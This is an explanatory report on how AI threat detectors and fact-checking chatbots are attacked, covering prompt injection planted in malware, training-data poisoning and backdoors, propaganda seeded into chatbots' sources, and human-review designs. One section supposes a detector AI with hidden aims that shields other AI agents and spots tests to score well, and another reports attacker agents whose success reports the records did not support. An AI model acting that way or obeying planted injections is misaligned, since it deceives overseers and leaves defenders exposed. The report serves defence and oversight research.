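An attacker can tamper with the item a detector examines, the data it learns from, the model or its updates, or the sources a fact-checking chatbot reads. Attackers have clearly tried some of these attacks. Public evidence that they succeeded is strongest for chatbots' sources and weakest for the model itself.

| What the attacker tampers with | Who is exposed | Attempts | Effect on verdicts |
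|---|---|---|---|
| The item | Whoever receives it | Several malware samples | Failed or unproven in the cases below |
| The training data | Everyone who uses the model | Propaganda in a public web archive | Shown in laboratory experiments |
| The model or its updates | Everyone who installs them | Attacks on AI developers' tools | Proved possible in theory |
| A chatbot's sources | Anyone who asks about the topic | Networks of propaganda sites | Real on some topics, though researchers dispute how often |

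### Malware that addresses AI analysts

A language model receives text that contains both its instructions and the item it should judge. An attacker can therefore put text in the item that looks like an instruction, a trick called prompt injection.

In June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a program to VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) reports that the program's code contained a message telling any AI that read it to ignore its instructions and report that it had found no malware. Check Point, a security company, gave the file to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and neither followed the message's instructions. Check Point's summary, *AI Evasion*, adds that the company's analysis system flagged the file as malicious and noted the attempted prompt injection. The message may even have made the program easier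 to identify, since legitimate software has little reason to contain one.

Check Point believes this was the first documented case of its kind. The program looked unfinished, and the researchers could only guess why its author had included the message.

SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a later sample from more serious attackers, a program that steals passwords and browser data from Mac computers. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, is highly confident that the program belongs to a group of programs aligned with North Korea. The program contains 38 fake system messages, apparently meant to make an AI agent treat its own session as failing and abandon or refuse the analysis.

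An abandoned analysis helps the attacker only if the organisation treats it as a finding that the program is harmless, or never returns to it. This could happen, because in the experiment by Tsegai and colleagues, GPT-4.1 often dismissed real attack alerts when its searches returned nothing. But if the organisation sent every unfinished analysis to a person, the fake messages would draw attention to the program.

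SentinelLABS examined the program's code but doesn't report testing the messages on an AI agent, so there is no evidence that they work. A month after someone uploaded the program to VirusTotal, the scanners there that examine files without running them still didn't detect it. That isn't evidence either, because the messages target language models that read and interpret a file, not these scanners. SentinelLABS also lists two other malicious programs with text aimed at AI analysts, so attackers have kept trying since 2025.

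Researchers can only report the samples that reach them. If a message in a file fooled the only AI analyst that examined it, the analyst would close the alert, and probably no one would report the file. The lack of known successes is therefore some evidence, but not strong evidence, that these tricks rarely work.

### Attackers who rehearse

An attacker can also test malware against a detector before using it. In May 2026, Sophos, another security company, found someone doing this using about a dozen AI agents. According to Sophos's *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection*, the attacker had set up simulated computers, one protected by Sophos's product, one by CrowdStrike's and one with no protection for comparison. The agents read published security research, used it to write malware, then tested and revised the malware. They produced nearly 80 modules that tested more than 70 techniques.

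The agents reported mostly failures at first and almost only successes later. Sophos found that the test records don't necessarily support these reports, and couldn't explain the discrepancy. It discovered the operation because files in the attacker's test folder set off alerts, so at least some of the malware was detected.

Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) links the same operator to later ransomware attacks and data theft. Such attacks can succeed for many reasons besides undetected malware, so they don't show how well the rehearsal worked. The effect on speed is clearer, since Sophos estimates that the agents cut weeks of work to days.

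Speed matters because rehearsal makes a low miss rate less reassuring. Suppose a detector misses 1% of the variants of a program, at random. An attacker who sends one untested variant has a 1% chance of getting it through. An attacker who can privately test 300 variants has a 95% chance of finding at least one that the detector misses, because

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The attacker can then use that variant against every organisation with the same detector. But variants resemble one another, so a detector that catches one will often catch the rest, and the attacker may need many more attempts. Vendor updates can also close a gap before the attacker uses it.

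Check Point, SentinelOne and Sophos all sell security products, so they benefit when people worry about new threats. But Check Point reported an attack that failed, and Sophos questioned the attacker's apparent success, which makes those two companies' accounts more credible.

### Training data and updates

If someone plants training examples that link a chosen feature with the verdict "harmless", the detector may learn to clear anything with that feature. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a language model with 13 billion parameters. In the study's main experiments, models learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It may take more examples to teach a detector to misjudge one kind of attack while otherwise working normally.

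DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council that studies influence operations, also looked for propaganda in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many AI developers use for training. It searched for English-language articles from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. The archive held 37 in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. That is still a tiny share, since each monthly release of the archive contains about two billion items.

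Pages in the archive may not get into a model. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose training data ends in December 2023, the first sentence of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT. The article made false claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. But it reproduced nothing from another Russian operation, though the archive held nearly 10,000 of the operation's pages. Most Pravda articles were too recent to test.

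DFRLab tested a base version of Llama, which continues whatever text it receives and hasn't had the further training that turns it into a chatbot. Its output shows that it had memorised the article, but not that a chatbot built on it would call the claims true. DFRLab predicts that Pravda's articles will "almost certainly" skew future models, but it infers this from their presence in the archive.

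An attacker could also alter the model itself or an update that the vendor sends to every customer. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a flaw in it that no practical amount of output testing will reveal.

Attacks on the software that AI developers use are already common enough that Sophos calls them the top and immediate risk for any organisation with a development team. In one case, a compromised add-on for a code editor stole developers' passwords and keys. In another, at least 19 fake software packages got AI assistants to hand over such credentials. These attackers wanted access, and Sophos doesn't link either case to a change in a detector's verdicts. However, someone with stolen credentials might be able to make such a change, for example by adding an exclusion to a detection rule. The exclusion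 might attract little notice and could last, since Dhananjeyan and U found that maintainers seldom withdraw exclusions.

### What fact-checking chatbots read

Chatbots often search the web before answering a question about the news, so an attacker can change their answers without modifying the model. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) describes a demonstration on Chinese state television. An industry insider made up a fitness wristband with impossible specifications and used software to generate more than ten fake articles about it. Within days, two AI models ranked it highly. Because the wristband didn't exist, there were no genuine reviews to contradict the fake articles.

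The best-known claim about propaganda comes from Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), who work for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, they reported that the Pravda network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to influence chatbots, and that ten leading chatbots repeated its false claims in 33% of their answers.

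Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. They asked four chatbots 13 questions repeatedly and collected 416 answers. Of these, 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning that the claim was unverified or disputed. They criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions designed to get past chatbots' safeguards, and for counting answers as repeating a claim even when they identified it as disinformation.

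The chatbots cited the Pravda network almost entirely in response to questions about narrow claims that mainstream outlets hadn't covered. Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to "data voids", topics with little reliable coverage, rather than to deliberate manipulation. However, planted material should work best where it has the least competition, so successful manipulation could produce the same pattern. They respond that Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately and doesn't concentrate on neglected topics. That is a reasonable argument about the network's intentions, but a reader who asks about an obscure claim may get propaganda whether or not the network targeted that topic.

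Later studies have not settled how common the problem is. Researchers at Demos, a British think tank, tested five models on claims made by a fake human rights organisation set up by the founder of Russia's Wagner Group. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 52% of answers rejected or debunked the claims in some way and 16.6% served the propagandists' interests. OpenAI replied that its model in the test was available only to developers and had since been retired.

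Miller, who led the Demos research, argues in *AI Manipulation* (2026) that the organisation designed its sites for AI systems to read, citing the fact that 98% of the pages examined let AI crawlers extract unlimited text. The flyingpenguin blog post *Haversack of RAG* objects that a common website plugin produces this setting automatically and that Demos's own site has it too. It also points out that the study didn't establish whether the models had found the claims online or learned them in training.

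The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) focused on topics that mainstream outlets had barely covered and reported the highest figures of all.

| Study | Subject of the questions | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | False claims spread by the Pravda network | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Well-known and obscure false claims | 5% |
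| Miller | 50 claims by one fake organisation | 16.6% |
| GDI | Contested topics with little mainstream coverage | 70% (Claude Sonnet 5), 71% (Mistral Large) |

The studies used different models and definitions, and GDI counted contested claims as well as false ones. But the choice of questions probably explains much of the variation. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) argue that earlier research relied on too few questions, and they built a system for asking many more. They found that leading chatbots repeat Kremlin propaganda much less often than that research suggested, especially in answer to general questions about Ukraine. When chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time.

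The sources an AI assistant cites can also depend on the language it answers in. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Russian-speaking voters were therefore much more exposed to these sources, though citing a source isn't the same as endorsing it. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources. The rate didn't rise before the election, but that doesn't rule out a propaganda network that published steadily all year.

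A chatbot can therefore repeat propaganda rarely on average but often on the topics a propagandist cares about, just as the tampered email detector still scored 99%. If a chatbot repeated propaganda in 70% of its answers about neglected topics, and one question in 70 concerned such a topic, only 1% of all its answers would be affected. People may ask more of these questions when fact-checking than in ordinary use, because they ask about claims that have just appeared in their feeds. A newly invented claim has no reliable coverage until someone checks it, and there are now fewer fact-checking organisations to do so.

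### A detector with aims of its own

In all of these cases, an outsider causes the detector's errors. In principle, a detector could also make errors deliberately if it were a general-purpose AI model whose training had given it unintended aims. Some companies already use AI to check their AI agents' actions for attacks. If a model in that role tended to protect other AI agents, it could mark their harmful actions as safe while judging everything else accurately.

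A detector with its own aims would be harder to expose than one that an outsider had subverted to ignore one kind of attack. If testers guessed which kind and planted 100 examples, the outsider's detector would miss them all. But if a detector with its own aims recognised 97 of the 100 as tests and flagged only those, it would score 97%, like a good detector with ordinary flaws. It would still miss every attack of that kind that it classified as real.

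The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warns that models already distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected. This ability isn't evidence of hidden aims, because a model that recognises a test may behave the same way outside it. No detector in the malware or propaganda cases above pursued hidden aims.

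*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires, among other things, having accurate information about one's surroundings and having subsystems whose goals are sufficiently aligned with one's own. A detector with its own aims would undermine both, because the misaligned subsystem would be the one meant to report trouble. A simple spam filter couldn't plan a deception, so the concern applies to the general-purpose models that organisations have begun to use for triage.

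## Whether unaided human detection is worth keeping

A detector that can fail without anyone noticing needs a backup, but people may not be a good one. Maintaining people's ability to detect threats without AI takes time and money, and much of the evidence suggests that they detect them poorly.

### How well people spot fakes

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) describes an online game in which 1,768 people judged whether voice recordings were real or made with AI. About half the recordings were fakes, from 138 different systems. People caught 71.2% of the fakes but accepted only 64.1% of the real recordings. An AI detector was right 94.5% of the time. In its worst category, fakes made with language models for speech, it caught 83.7%, while people caught 65.9%.

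In a 2021 version of the game, people caught 72.9% of fakes and accepted 72.7% of real recordings. By the 2026 game, people's ability to tell fakes from real recordings, measured by d′, had fallen from about 1.2 to 0.9, probably because the fakes have improved. The 2026 game also used different real recordings, which may have been harder to recognise as real. Müller and Choong conclude that people are no worse at hearing the signs of a fake but have become more sceptical of all recordings. Greater scepticism alone can't explain the results, because it would have led people to catch more fakes.

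False alarms matter most when fakes are rare. If 10 of 1,000 voice messages were fake, people who judged them as the players did would catch seven and reject about 355 real ones. An AI detector that was right 94.5% of the time on both real and fake messages would catch nine and reject about 54 real ones. However, Müller and Choong warn that such detectors often do badly on fakes from systems that are new to them.

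People do better with some images. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) had 524 people judge pictures of faces, half of them fake, before and after a short lesson. Some learned about flaws common to many image generators, and others learned only about the flaws of the generator that had made the fakes they saw. The table shows the share of pictures they judged correctly for three of the five generators.

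| Generator | General lesson: before and after | Specific lesson: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 56.5%, 67.6% | 58.0%, 68.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 88.0%, 81.2% | 89.4%, 97.4% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 75.1%, 75.7% | 82.0%, 93.9% |

Faces from the newer generators were easier to spot, apparently because they looked too polished. When 342 participants returned five months after the lessons, their accuracy hadn't fallen significantly. This is good evidence that some people can learn to spot fakes.

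But outside an experiment, people seldom know which generator made a picture, so the general lesson is the more realistic test. It did not improve accuracy on GPT-5's faces, and it lowered accuracy on Stable Diffusion's because participants began to mistake more real photographs for fakes. Developers can also fix the flaws that a lesson teaches people to look for.

People also differ in how well they detect fakes. In *What I See is What I Hear*, Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested 80 people on video clips. Hearing participants judged 88.0% of the clips correctly, compared with 76.4% for participants who were deaf, hard of hearing or used cochlear implants. When only the sound was fake, deaf participants without implants caught 41.2% of the fakes, while hearing participants caught 90.3%. An attacker who knows the victim can choose the kind of fake that the victim is least able to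 detect.

### What phishing training achieves

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which UC San Diego Health sent simulated phishing emails to 19,789 of its employees over eight months. Employees in four randomly chosen groups saw a training page if they clicked the link, while those in a control group saw an error message.

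The trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. After adjusting for differences such as which emails people received, their odds of clicking were 9.5% lower (95% confidence interval 5.0% to 13.7%). The choice of email mattered far more, with 1.8% of recipients clicking on a message about their Outlook password and 30.8% clicking on one about vacation policy. Over the whole trial, 56% of employees clicked at least once.

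The 1.7-point difference measures the effect of running the programme, which many employees barely took part in. Only those who clicked received training, over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed 24% of them. Employees who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking again than those who received one but didn't complete it. They may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the lower odds, because employees who completed a non-interactive page showed no such benefit. But an interactive lesson takes more effort to finish, so the people who finish one may be more careful than those who finish a non-interactive page.

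Mirian argues in Marketplace's *Why cybersecurity training isn't enough to stop phishing hacks* (2025) for stronger systems that compensate for human error. That is a reasonable conclusion about preventing clicks, but the trial didn't measure how often people reported the emails. If 100 employees receive the same attack and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is

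1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

Even people who are individually poor at detecting malicious emails can be a good alarm as a group. Because the attacker needs only one person to click, the alarm is useful only if someone acts on a report quickly. It is much weaker against an email sent to a single employee.

### Attacks that outrun people

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It said that attackers' AI agents work faster than human attackers, search more exhaustively, learn instantly from failures and cost little to run at scale. It has also said that AI can cut the time attackers need to find weaknesses from weeks to minutes (The Record, *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*). If the attack itself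 takes minutes, an analyst who opens the alert an hour later can't prevent it.

This is a strong argument against making software wait for a person before it blocks an attack, but a weaker one against having people look for attacks the software missed. The spies in Mandiant's cases typically went undetected for about four months, which is plenty of time for a human investigation.

The growing number of attacks makes it impossible for people to check everything, but they can still check a sample. The sample size they need depends on what fraction of the items cleared by the detector are attacks, and hardly at all on how many cleared items there are. A company whose email traffic doubles can learn as much about its detector as before by reviewing the same number of randomly chosen cleared emails.

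The NCSC's report also gives reasons not to rely entirely on AI for defence. Attackers' AI agents are noisy and easy to detect for now, and standard security practice would prevent nearly everything the agency has seen. David Chismon, one of its chief technology officers, has warned that autonomous defensive systems aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

### The value of a weak second detector

A reviewer who is much worse than the AI can still be valuable if the two miss different attacks. The share of attacks that gets past both is

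AI's miss rate × reviewer's miss rate on the attacks that the AI missed

Analysts in Bono's trial overlooked 17% of the planted misses when they worked without AI and 46% when they saw the agent's verdicts. If an AI misses 10% of attacks, then at those rates 1.7% of all attacks would get past both the AI and an unaided reviewer, compared with 4.6% if the reviewer saw the AI's verdicts. With no review, all 10% would get through.

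These figures may be too optimistic. The planted misses were attacks that the agent had originally identified correctly, so they were no harder than usual. An attack that really fools the AI may also be harder for people. If a and b are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, the share that gets past both is

ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

The table applies this to an AI that misses 10% of attacks.

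| Reviewer's overall miss rate | Independent misses (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 5.1% |
| 46% | 4.6% | 6.1% | 9.1% |

A reviewer who misses 46% of attacks independently of the AI is more useful than one who misses 17% but tends to miss the same attacks as the AI (a correlation of 0.3).

How much people's mistakes overlap with an AI's depends on the task. Müller and Choong cite research in which people and AI detectors made complementary errors about fake voices. In their own study, however, fakes made with language models for speech were unusually hard for both to detect. If people and the AI missed these fakes independently of each other, about 5.6% would get past both.

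Extra reviewers also raise extra false alarms. In Bono's trial, analysts without AI called 35% of harmless emails malicious, and Müller and Choong's players rejected 36% of real recordings. Müller and Choong suggest sending people only the recordings that the AI classifies with low confidence. That would save effort, but nobody would review the mistakes it makes with high confidence.

### Outages and wrong answers

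People who can detect threats unaided are also a fallback if an AI detector breaks down or its supplier withdraws it. A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, says that human experts can't simply substitute for the new AI security tools, but that a well-educated cyber workforce is still needed. It also raises the question of how Britain can avoid depending on the companies that supply the best tools.

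Unaided human detection would be a limited fallback. In Fuchs's example of 4,500 alerts a day at ten minutes each, five analysts working eight hours could investigate 240, or about 5%. They couldn't replace the AI, but if they knew which accounts and servers mattered most, they could choose which alerts to investigate much better than someone picking at random.

Even when the AI is working, people need to know how to detect attacks and misinformation themselves in order to judge its answers. An analyst who has never traced a login through the logs can read an AI's explanation of one, but may not notice that it leaves out an important step. An organisation also needs people with this knowledge to establish the correct answers when it measures its detector's recall.

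### The XZ Utils backdoor

People might also discover kinds of attack that no detector is designed to find. A well-known recent example involves XZ Utils, free compression tools used on many Linux systems. In early 2024, someone with the access of a trusted developer put a backdoor in two new versions. The backdoor interfered with SSH, a standard way to log in to a computer remotely, and would probably have let an attacker in.

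An engineer, Andres Freund, discovered the XZ Utils backdoor by accident. Freund's announcement, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), describes SSH logins using a lot of processing power and Valgrind, a tool for finding memory errors, reporting problems. A login attempt that normally took 0.3 seconds took 0.8. Freund traced the cause to XZ Utils, at first suspecting only the copy distributed by Debian, a version of Linux. By then the backdoored versions were mostly in pre-release systems, so few people had installed them.

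The attacker designed the attack to evade both people and software. One essential part was in the packages that users downloaded but not in the public source code. *The xz attack shell script* explains that the rest was compressed and encrypted inside files that looked like ordinary test data, in a folder that already contained many such files. The backdoor also stayed inactive if it detected certain debugging tools. Someone had asked an automated testing service to switch off a feature, which kept the backdoor out of the versions it tested.

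The case supports keeping people who understand their systems well enough to notice when something is odd. It is weaker evidence for keeping people who look for threats. Freund was "not a security researcher", and found the backdoor using skills in measuring and debugging software. People who reviewed the code or packaged it for Linux had missed the backdoor, though they might have been expected to find it.

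Freund also relied heavily on software tools, though none of them identified XZ Utils as malicious. A program that timed logins could have flagged the extra half second, but someone would still have had to decide that the delay was worth investigating, and many engineers might not have. A single success also can't show how often people find such attacks, because nobody knows how many backdoors remain hidden.

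AI has become much better at this kind of discovery since 2024. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, as saying that AI is helping people find and fix software flaws "faster than ever". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, although the test contained no planted flaw. An AI agent could probably investigate every slow login if someone asked it to. The XZ case is therefore still a good reason to investigate unexplained oddities, but it is no longer strong evidence that only a person can do so.

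### A second AI as the reviewer

If a reviewer is valuable because it is independent, a second AI from a different developer might provide that independence. It could also review everything, which people can't. The table is again based on a first AI that misses 10% of attacks.

| Reviewer | Attacks that get past both |
|---|---|
| Second AI that misses 10%, independently | 1.0% |
| Second AI that misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.5 | 5.5% |
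| Person who misses 17%, independently, and reads every cleared item | 1.7% |
| The same person reading a random 5% of cleared items | 9.6% |

A second AI that misses many of the same attacks as the first would still stop far more attacks than a good analyst who has time to check only one in 20 of the items the first AI cleared. The second AI is therefore the better choice for routine checking.

It would also make attackers' rehearsals less useful. In the earlier example, testing 300 variants gave an attacker a 95% chance of getting at least one past a detector that misses 1% of them. If each variant also had to get past an independent second detector with the same miss rate, the chance would drop to about 3%.

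But two AIs from different companies may not be independent. They may have learned from the same public reports of attacks, or run on the same underlying model. An attacker can also test an attack against both beforehand, as the attacker Sophos found did with two companies' products. A second detector would probably be more independent if it examined different evidence, such as how a program behaves instead of its code.

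Finding out how independent they are is difficult. Suppose there are 100 attacks and each AI catches 90. A standard way to estimate the total from two incomplete counts is

attacks the first caught × attacks the second caught / attacks both caught

If their misses are independent, both AIs catch the same 81 attacks, and the formula correctly gives a total of 100. Together they find 99, so the company estimates that one attack got past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both catch the same 85.5 attacks or so on average, and the formula gives 94.7. Together they find 94.5, so the company would conclude that almost nothing got past both, when 5.5 attacks did. The more blind spots the two AIs share, the more they agree and the better both appear to be.

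To find this out, the company needs evidence that doesn't come from either AI. It could phone a supplier on a known number to ask whether an invoice is genuine, or place its own fake attacks among the emails. AI agents could do some of this work, but someone would still have to establish that they don't share the blind spots of the first two AIs.

Defenders also need people to decide how much disruption a suspected attack justifies. An attacker's agent can fail a thousand times with little consequence, but a defender's agent that wrongly disconnects a hospital's servers could endanger patients. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) says that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers, which may partly refer to this difference. According to Computer Weekly, the agency's plan for national cyber defence nonetheless envisages agents that find weaknesses and defend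 against them, possibly without human intervention. DIGIT reports that the NCSC's guidance recommends human oversight for riskier uses of AI agents, with named people or groups responsible.

### Specialists and the public

The case for keeping unaided detection is much stronger for specialists than for the public. An organisation may need only a few people who can investigate a sample of the items the AI has cleared, establish what happened and keep the most important systems safe during an outage. It can give them practice time and feedback on their mistakes. General technical knowledge isn't enough, though. In Müller and Choong's study, people who rated themselves as IT experts were only about four percentage points more accurate than the other participants.

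Training the whole public to recognise fakes by sight or sound seems unlikely to be worth the effort. The lessons that worked best in Guo and colleagues' study were specific to one generator, so people would need new ones as generators changed. Pasternak and colleagues cite research suggesting that general warnings about manipulated media may make people more likely to reject real clips without helping them spot fakes. That would help people dismiss genuine recordings of their own wrongdoing as fakes.

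People can protect themselves in ways that don't depend on spotting fakes. Müller and Choong cite a case in which a finance worker paid out $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. Calling the real officer on a known number before paying would probably have prevented the loss, however good the fake was.

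## Designs that shape each decision

An organisation that keeps people who can detect threats has to decide which items they look at and what they see first. A "human in the loop" can have any of three jobs. An approver confirms or rejects every verdict the AI gives. An exception handler works only on the items the AI flags or is unsure about. A supervisor watches the detector as a whole and can pause it, change its settings or reverse its actions.

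| Role | What the person sees | Errors the person can catch | Errors the person never sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver | Every item, with the AI's verdict | False alarms and misses | Attacks that never reached the AI |
| Exception handler | Flagged and uncertain items | False alarms, and attacks the AI was unsure about | Attacks the AI confidently cleared |
| Supervisor | Totals, trends and complaints | Sudden changes, such as a wave of blocked invoices | Single misses, and a slow fall in recall that looks like fewer attacks |

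Analysts see the attacks that the AI confidently clears only if they must approve each of its decisions, but no organisation can afford to have people approve thousands of alerts a day. Microsoft's triage agent closes reports it classifies as harmless without review, so analysts handle only the exceptions.

Approvers also miss many errors in what they review. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Correct suggestions probably raised the higher figures, so these gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, but even the experts often followed wrong suggestions.

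Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, built an AI assistant for a university's security operations centre (SOC). It gathers evidence about an alert and drafts a report with a verdict, which an analyst can accept or change. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 alerts. They reused at least some of its text in 91% of their reports but kept its verdict in only 67%, so they didn't just approve its drafts automatically.

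However, nearly all the analysts' changes made the verdict less alarming. The published counts imply that the analysts kept all 38 of the assistant's "benign" verdicts and made a verdict more alarming only twice, both times when the assistant had been uncertain. Nobody independently checked the assistant's accuracy, so it may have been right all 38 times.

### Judging before seeing the verdict

Cognitive forcing is any design that makes people think before they can accept advice. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt hasty conclusions.

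In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three ways of presenting AI advice. Participants looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. One design hid the advice until the participant asked for it. Another made participants answer first and then let them revise. The third made them wait 30 seconds for the advice. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient.

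| | No AI | Advice and explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI. It also made no significant difference overall. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) points out that forcing also makes people rely less on correct advice. The averages in the table imply that accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%.

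If those rough figures held for a detector that was wrong 5% of the time, forcing would cause about five errors for each one it prevented. That could still be worthwhile if the prevented errors were missed attacks and the new ones were false alarms.

A newer experiment found a smaller drawback. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, gave trainee teachers classroom problems with AI recommendations, half of them misleading. When the advice was misleading, those who recorded their own answer first were right 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% of those who saw the advice first. When the advice was good, the figures were 65.2% and 66.2%. The difference on good advice wasn't statistically significant, but the confidence interval includes a loss of about 12 percentage points, so judging first may still reduce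 accuracy when the advice is good.

People can also abandon a correct judgement once they see the AI's. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people judged whether defendants were guilty. In the case where the AI was wrong, 66% of those who judged before seeing its verdict were right at first, but only 43% were right after seeing it. That was not significantly better than the 34% who were right among people who saw the verdict first.

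*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

A less demanding version shows the advice only when the person and the AI disagree. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* with 86 people who judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. Overall accuracy was about the same as when people saw the advice from the start. When participants judged correctly and then saw wrong advice, they kept their answer 84% of the time. But in about a quarter of the cases the AI got wrong, the person had made the same mistake, so no disagreement prompted them to look again.

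### One email through two designs

Suppose an employee reports an email that imitates a supplier's invoice, and the AI wrongly judges it harmless.

When the AI's verdict comes first, the analyst opens the report, reads "harmless" and a plausible explanation, looks over the email and decides. If the analyst judges first, they see only the email and its technical details and record a decision. If that decision matches the AI's verdict, the case ends. If not, the analyst sees the verdict and explanation and decides again.

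The example's miss rates for the first look, 46% with the verdict and 17% without AI, come from Bono's trial. Its rates for the second look come from Kokje and colleagues, whose participants gave up a correct answer 16% of the time when the AI contradicted it, and a wrong answer about 59% of the time. The example also assumes that the first look takes 1.8 minutes in both designs, the time Bono's analysts spent on a harmless email when they had the verdict, and that the second look takes one minute.

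| | Verdict first | Judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of missing the attack | 46% | 30% |
| Chance of a false alarm if the email is harmless | 14% | 14% |
| Average time on a harmless email | 1.8 minutes | 2.2 minutes |

On these figures, having analysts judge first prevents about a third of the misses and takes about a fifth more time. But analysts may abandon correct judgements more often than people comparing faces do. If they abandoned them about 35% of the time, as participants did in Agudo and colleagues' study, they would miss 46% of the attacks and the benefit would disappear. Judging an email without the AI's summary may also take longer than 1.8 minutes.

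The organisation could preserve the first analyst's judgement by sending disagreements to a second analyst instead of asking the first to reconsider. The first analyst would then flag 83% of these attacks, but also 35% of harmless emails, and the second analyst would have to review them all.

### Explanations that people can check

Explaining an AI's verdict can help people notice errors, but it can also make them more likely to accept wrong advice. Across five experiments with 731 people, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. An explanation such as "the sender is a known supplier" saves the analyst little work if they must still look up the sender. Showing the supplier's real address beside the sender's lets them compare the two in seconds.

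Analysts used Banstola and colleagues' assistant far more often once it showed them the pages it had searched. The assistant first reported its search results as text, and analysts used it on only three alerts in more than four weeks. One insisted on repeating every search by hand. After the researchers had the software attach screenshots of the pages, analysts used it on 105 alerts in two months and kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of the resulting reports.

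This shows that analysts prefer evidence they can check, but not that they caught more errors. A screenshot proves that a search returned a certain result, but not that the AI searched for the right thing. Searching for the wrong thing was the main problem when GPT-4.1 dismissed attack alerts in Tsegai and colleagues' experiment.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four kinds of explanation. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each triaged four alerts per kind.

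| Explanation | Accuracy | Seconds per alert | Reported workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| What would change the verdict | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Confidence score, with reasons on request | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

Participants were fastest with written reasons, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. Rajhans still recommends them as the main explanation for junior analysts, which seems unwise. The study is small. Rajhans also doesn't report separate results for right and wrong AI advice, so the more accurate groups may have followed good advice more often. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software.

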